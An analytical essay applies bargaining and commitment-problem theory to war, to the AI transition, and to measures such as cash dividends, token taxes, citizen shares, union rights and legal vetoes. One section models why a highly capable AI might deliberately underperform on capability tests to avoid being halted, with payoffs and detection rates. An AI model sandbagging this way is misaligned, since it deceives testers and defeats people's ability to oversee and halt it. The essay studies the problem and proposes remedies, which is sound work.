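A fight this year leaves £160, of which Ben can expect £144 and Ada £16. Both would do better if Ada let Ben have the whole £100 this year and £50 next year. But next year Ada could expect £72 from a fight (nine-tenths of £80), so she would not settle for the remaining £50. That would leave Ben at most £28 next year, and at most £128 over the two years. This is less than the £144 he can expect from fighting now, so he fights, and the fight destroys £40 that they could have shared.

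Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used a longer version of this model to show that a declining state may attack a rising one even if neither has misjudged the other and both agree on who would probably win. The declining state may attack because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon thinks this made German leaders readier to risk war in 1914. Russia was growing stronger and would soon be able to press harder in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise.

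The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same structure in coups and civil wars. The parties cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and their relative power is changing. Each can lock in a share by using force or some other power, but doing so destroys part of what they are dividing. If they value next year's money as much as this year's, a deal is bound to fail when the rising party's expected payoff from fighting grows by more than fighting would destroy. Ada's payoff grows by £56, from £16 to £72, and fighting would destroy only £40. If Ben's chance of winning fell only to one in two, her payoff would grow by £24. An equal division next year would give Ben £50, so she could keep the peace by paying him at least £94 this year.

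A slow decline in bargaining power makes a fight less likely, but the weaker side can also lose everything without fighting. Powell describes a model in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. If each small transfer changes their strength only slightly, the weaker state keeps giving up land, because at every step fighting is no better than conceding. People who hand over decisions to AI one at a time could be in a similar position.

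As one remedy, Fearon suggests that the rising party give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which left the rivals with less reason to attack.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's reasoning implies a significant risk of war between countries racing to build advanced AI, before any one of them succeeds. The leader could gain by promising to share, because 80 per cent of a very large total is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it, as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out. But the other countries have to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems learn to follow, although current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. It also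 considers whether keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries would be better, an approach that resembles Fearon's remedy.

### Why people might halt AI that could benefit them

Mohseni applies the theory to people who must decide whether to let AI become more capable and more independent of them. After a first period, they can halt the transition and keep the terms they have. If they let it continue, they must bargain again with an AI that may need them less, be able to hurt them more and hold out longer. They halt when they expect the second bargain to leave them worse off than the first.

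In one of Mohseni's examples, an AI with an alignment of 0.8 at first leaves people all the resources, and their welfare is 0.95, compared with 0.63 before AI. The next AI would be fifty times as capable and would make people's resources more than three times as productive, so 30 per cent of the resources would keep people just as well off. With 35 per cent, both people and the AI would be better off than if people halted development. But if the next AI had all the bargaining power, people could count on getting 30 per cent only if its alignment were at least 0.995. Because its alignment is only 0.8, people halt development, and both sides lose the gain.

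Mohseni varied the second AI's independence and bargaining power in this example. When the AI had no alignment, 65 per cent of cases ended with people halting even though both sides could have gained from continuing. This share rose to 86 per cent at an alignment of 0.8, because people then had better terms to protect. It fell to 43 per cent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

If the AI could commit in the first period to giving people a share in the second, people would never halt a transition that could benefit both sides. Mohseni therefore advises building ways to bind AI while people can still halt the transition, since any terms they agree later will reflect their weaker position. These methods would have to keep working on an AI that may eventually outwit whoever enforces them. Fearon's remedy, for example a rule that people keep control of the power stations and chip factories, might be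 easier to check.

The result assumes that people can halt the transition and that halting it preserves their current terms. Neither is certain if other countries carry on. It also treats humanity as one party, but the companies and governments that could halt the transition may expect to do well from the second bargain even if most people do badly.

### Why a capable AI might hide its abilities

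People can halt the transition at the right time only if they know how capable an AI is. Suppose half of all highly capable systems are aligned and the other half are misaligned, and that people gain 20 from letting an aligned one continue but lose 80 from a misaligned one. If people cannot tell them apart, they lose 30 on average by letting one continue, so they will halt any system they know to be highly capable. This gives such a system a reason to do badly on capability tests.

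Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, hiding its capability lowers its payoff by 2, and testers catch half of the systems that hide. Hiding then has an expected payoff of 10 × ½ − 2 = 3, while an honest system is halted and gets nothing. Mohseni proves that in this situation every highly capable AI hides, whether or not it is aligned. A low score is then weak evidence of low capability, and catching an AI hiding does not show that it is misaligned. If testers caught nine in ten, hiding would be worth −1 to an AI that cared only about continuing, so it would have no reason to hide.

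The proof also requires highly capable systems to be fairly rare. If an ordinary AI is worth 10 to people, they will trust low scores only if at most 40 per cent of systems are highly capable. Above that, they would do better to halt low scorers too, so hiding would no longer help, and the model has no stable outcome in which everyone follows a fixed rule. Mohseni also assumes that capability and alignment are unrelated. Researchers have got language models to underperform deliberately on such tests, which shows that models can do it but not that they will do it for this reason.

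Mohseni advises basing the decision to halt an AI on more than its capability. People could let an AI that reveals its abilities keep running under close supervision. In the example, the AI would do better by being honest if running under supervision were worth more than 3 to it. People would agree to this arrangement only if supervision made highly capable systems worth running on average.

### Income and the power to refuse

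The same problem affects promises that governments and companies make to people. Britain's rulers gave people the vote partly because nobody would have trusted a promise of money. Some proposals for the age of AI would give people an income, while others would give them the power to withhold something that other people need.

| Measure | What people could later refuse | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
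| Cash payments | Nothing | A government that needs the money elsewhere |
| Taxes on AI use | Nothing | The government, foreign pressure, or users who avoid the tax |
| Shares in AI capital | Some company decisions, if the shares carry votes | Parliament, or a company that issues more shares |
| Union rights over adoption | New machines, and the work that still needs people | Employers who find a way round, or parliament |
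| Legal vetoes | Whatever the law says needs their consent | Parliament, or whoever appoints the people with the veto |

All five depend on someone enforcing the law, so they would not survive a ruler whose machines obeyed illegal orders.

### Cash payments

The simplest measure is for the state to pay everyone a regular income. Growiec and colleagues point out that no country has done this permanently. In a fast-growing economy, a fixed payment would soon be small relative to output per person. A payment of £10,000 is a quarter of output per person when that output is £40,000, but only 2.5 per cent if it rises tenfold. The state could tie the payment to income from capital, but owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases.

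Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, and that protection has held, but the formula for the dividend is set by ordinary law. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, which cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Politicians have argued over the size of the dividend ever since, and in 2025 it was $1,000, the same as in 1982 without adjusting for inflation.

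Alaskans can vote and the dividend is popular, so a payment to people with less political influence would probably be less secure. A grant of £50,000 today gives someone more independence than a promise of £5,000 a year for ten years, because nobody can cancel money already paid and savings help people hold out in a dispute. But a government can seldom afford to pay decades of support in advance, just as Ada could not give Ben more than £100 in the first year.

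### Taxes on AI use

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax" on AI use, named after the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill their customers. At 10 per cent, a company would pay 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The firms that rent out computing would check the number of tokens. If they could not, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model or, as a last resort, have auditors inspect how the model works. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would still get revenue.

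Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to look after citizens, as some oil states have. But the tax would not preserve that reason, because its revenue would not depend on citizens' work.

Companies could avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers. Other governments could also force a country to drop it. Canada abandoned its tax on digital services in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think countries acting together could better resist such pressure.

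The tax would raise prices, and some poorer users might no longer be able to afford the service. To avoid discouraging investment, it would apply only to final consumers, so a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would apparently pay nothing. The revenue would also shrink relative to the economy if software's share of income falls, as Growiec and colleagues predict, though Wossnig argues that it will not.

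### Shares in AI capital

Growiec and colleagues see more promise in giving everyone a share of the capital, or in taxing capital and paying out the proceeds. In one scheme, large companies would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would give each citizen an equal stake. Citizens' income would then grow with the capital, without a vote on each increase. The fund could include foreign companies by basing each one's contribution on its sales in the country.

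The shares would have to be impossible to sell. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and a small number of managers and investors ended up controlling much of the country's industry.

A ban on selling shares protects people's income, but they need votes to block a company's decisions. In Britain, a company needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change its constitution, so a citizens' fund with just over a quarter could block any such change. If ministers cast the fund's votes, however, that power goes to the government rather than to citizens. A company could also reduce the fund's share of the votes by issuing new shares to other people, unless the law forbade it. Ownership would be worth nothing if AI systems became strong enough to ignore it.

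Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan to cap the number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. They consider this similar to a capital tax because a few owners would still hold the machines. But the plan would affect bargaining power differently, because a government that issues permits can stop a company from building machines, whereas it usually collects a tax after they exist. Citizens would share in that power only while they controlled the government.

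### Union rights over adoption

In the early 1980s, London's print unions could stop a newspaper from appearing, and they used this power to keep computers out of typesetting. Rupert Murdoch secretly equipped a new printing plant in Wapping. When about 5,500 of his workers went on strike in January 1986, he dismissed them and printed his papers at Wapping.

In 1960, dockworkers on the American West Coast agreed to accept new machines, and in return employers paid about $29 million into a fund that supported early retirement and protected registered workers' pay. Containers later eliminated most of the old work, but the union kept its role in hiring, which gave it some control over who could do the work that remained. Its members are still among the best-paid manual workers in the country. The union made the deal while its consent was still valuable to employers. It was also lucky that trade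 grew and that employers could not easily relocate the ports.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026) reports that American unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI. Some of these gains provide only income, such as the $2,000 per year of service that Las Vegas hotel workers won in 2023 for anyone who loses their job to technology. The main contract for East Coast dockworkers preserves more of their bargaining power by banning fully automated equipment, but it expires in September 2030, when they will have to negotiate with whatever power they still have.

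A law can last longer than a contract. Since 1972, German employers have needed the agreement of a staff-elected works council, or a ruling from a conciliation board, to introduce technology that monitors staff. The Economic Policy Institute, which produced its proposals with a branch of America's main union federation, recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would strengthen unions, partly by stopping employers from permanently replacing strikers. This would make it harder to get around a strike by hiring other workers, but a strike cannot achieve much if the employer no longer needs the work.

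Union rights also tend to favour people who already have jobs. The West Coast fund did not cover lower-ranked dockworkers. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, contracts that protect existing staff could leave them even fewer openings. A data union would have a similar problem if it bargained only for people whose records AI companies want.

### Legal vetoes

A legal veto makes someone's consent necessary even if others could act without it. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, although they are able to do it. The law has kept petrol station attendants in work for more than seventy years, at some cost to drivers. Oregon had a similar law from 1951 but allowed self-service statewide in 2023, partly because stations could not find enough staff.

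Forethought suggests that international rules requiring people to supervise robots could delay a fully automated economy. These rules would be harder to maintain than New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, because a factory can move abroad, while a petrol station has to be near its customers. A supervisor with ten seconds to approve each decision would have little power. If the rules delayed by one year a treatment that could save 50,000 lives annually, those 50,000 people could die to preserve everyone else's bargaining power.

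Vetoes over political decisions may be worth more. For example, a rule could require the government to hold a referendum before it automates the police. But a government can sometimes get round a veto by changing who holds it. In 1911 Britain's House of Lords gave up its power to block most laws after the government threatened to have the king appoint hundreds of its supporters as new members. A veto held by all voters is harder to capture this way, though a government could still change the question or ignore the result.

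### When terms should expire

People who fix terms early may fix the wrong ones. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and ruled out amending that clause before then. Congress banned these imports from the first day it could. Without an end date, the clause might have lasted much longer.

Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set time, perhaps twenty years, unless lawmakers renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began under a temporary agreement, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the network. Talks on a permanent agreement started five years later.

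Renegotiation favours whoever has grown stronger in the meantime. America's partners in Intelsat could expect to know more about satellites in five years, whereas people who renegotiate with AI companies or AI systems in twenty years may have much less to offer than they do now. If a rule that protects people has to be renewed, the other side can wait for it to lapse.

One answer is to let permissions expire but keep basic protections in place. A parliament could allow AI to run the benefits office for five years at a time, with the work returning to people unless it voted otherwise. Citizens' shares and votes would have no end date, though a large majority could still amend the rules if they turned out badly. The same principle would suit rights for AI systems, since people still know little about which rights are wise. Expiring permissions would require the benefits office to pay for enough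 trained staff to take the work back, even in years when the AI did it better.
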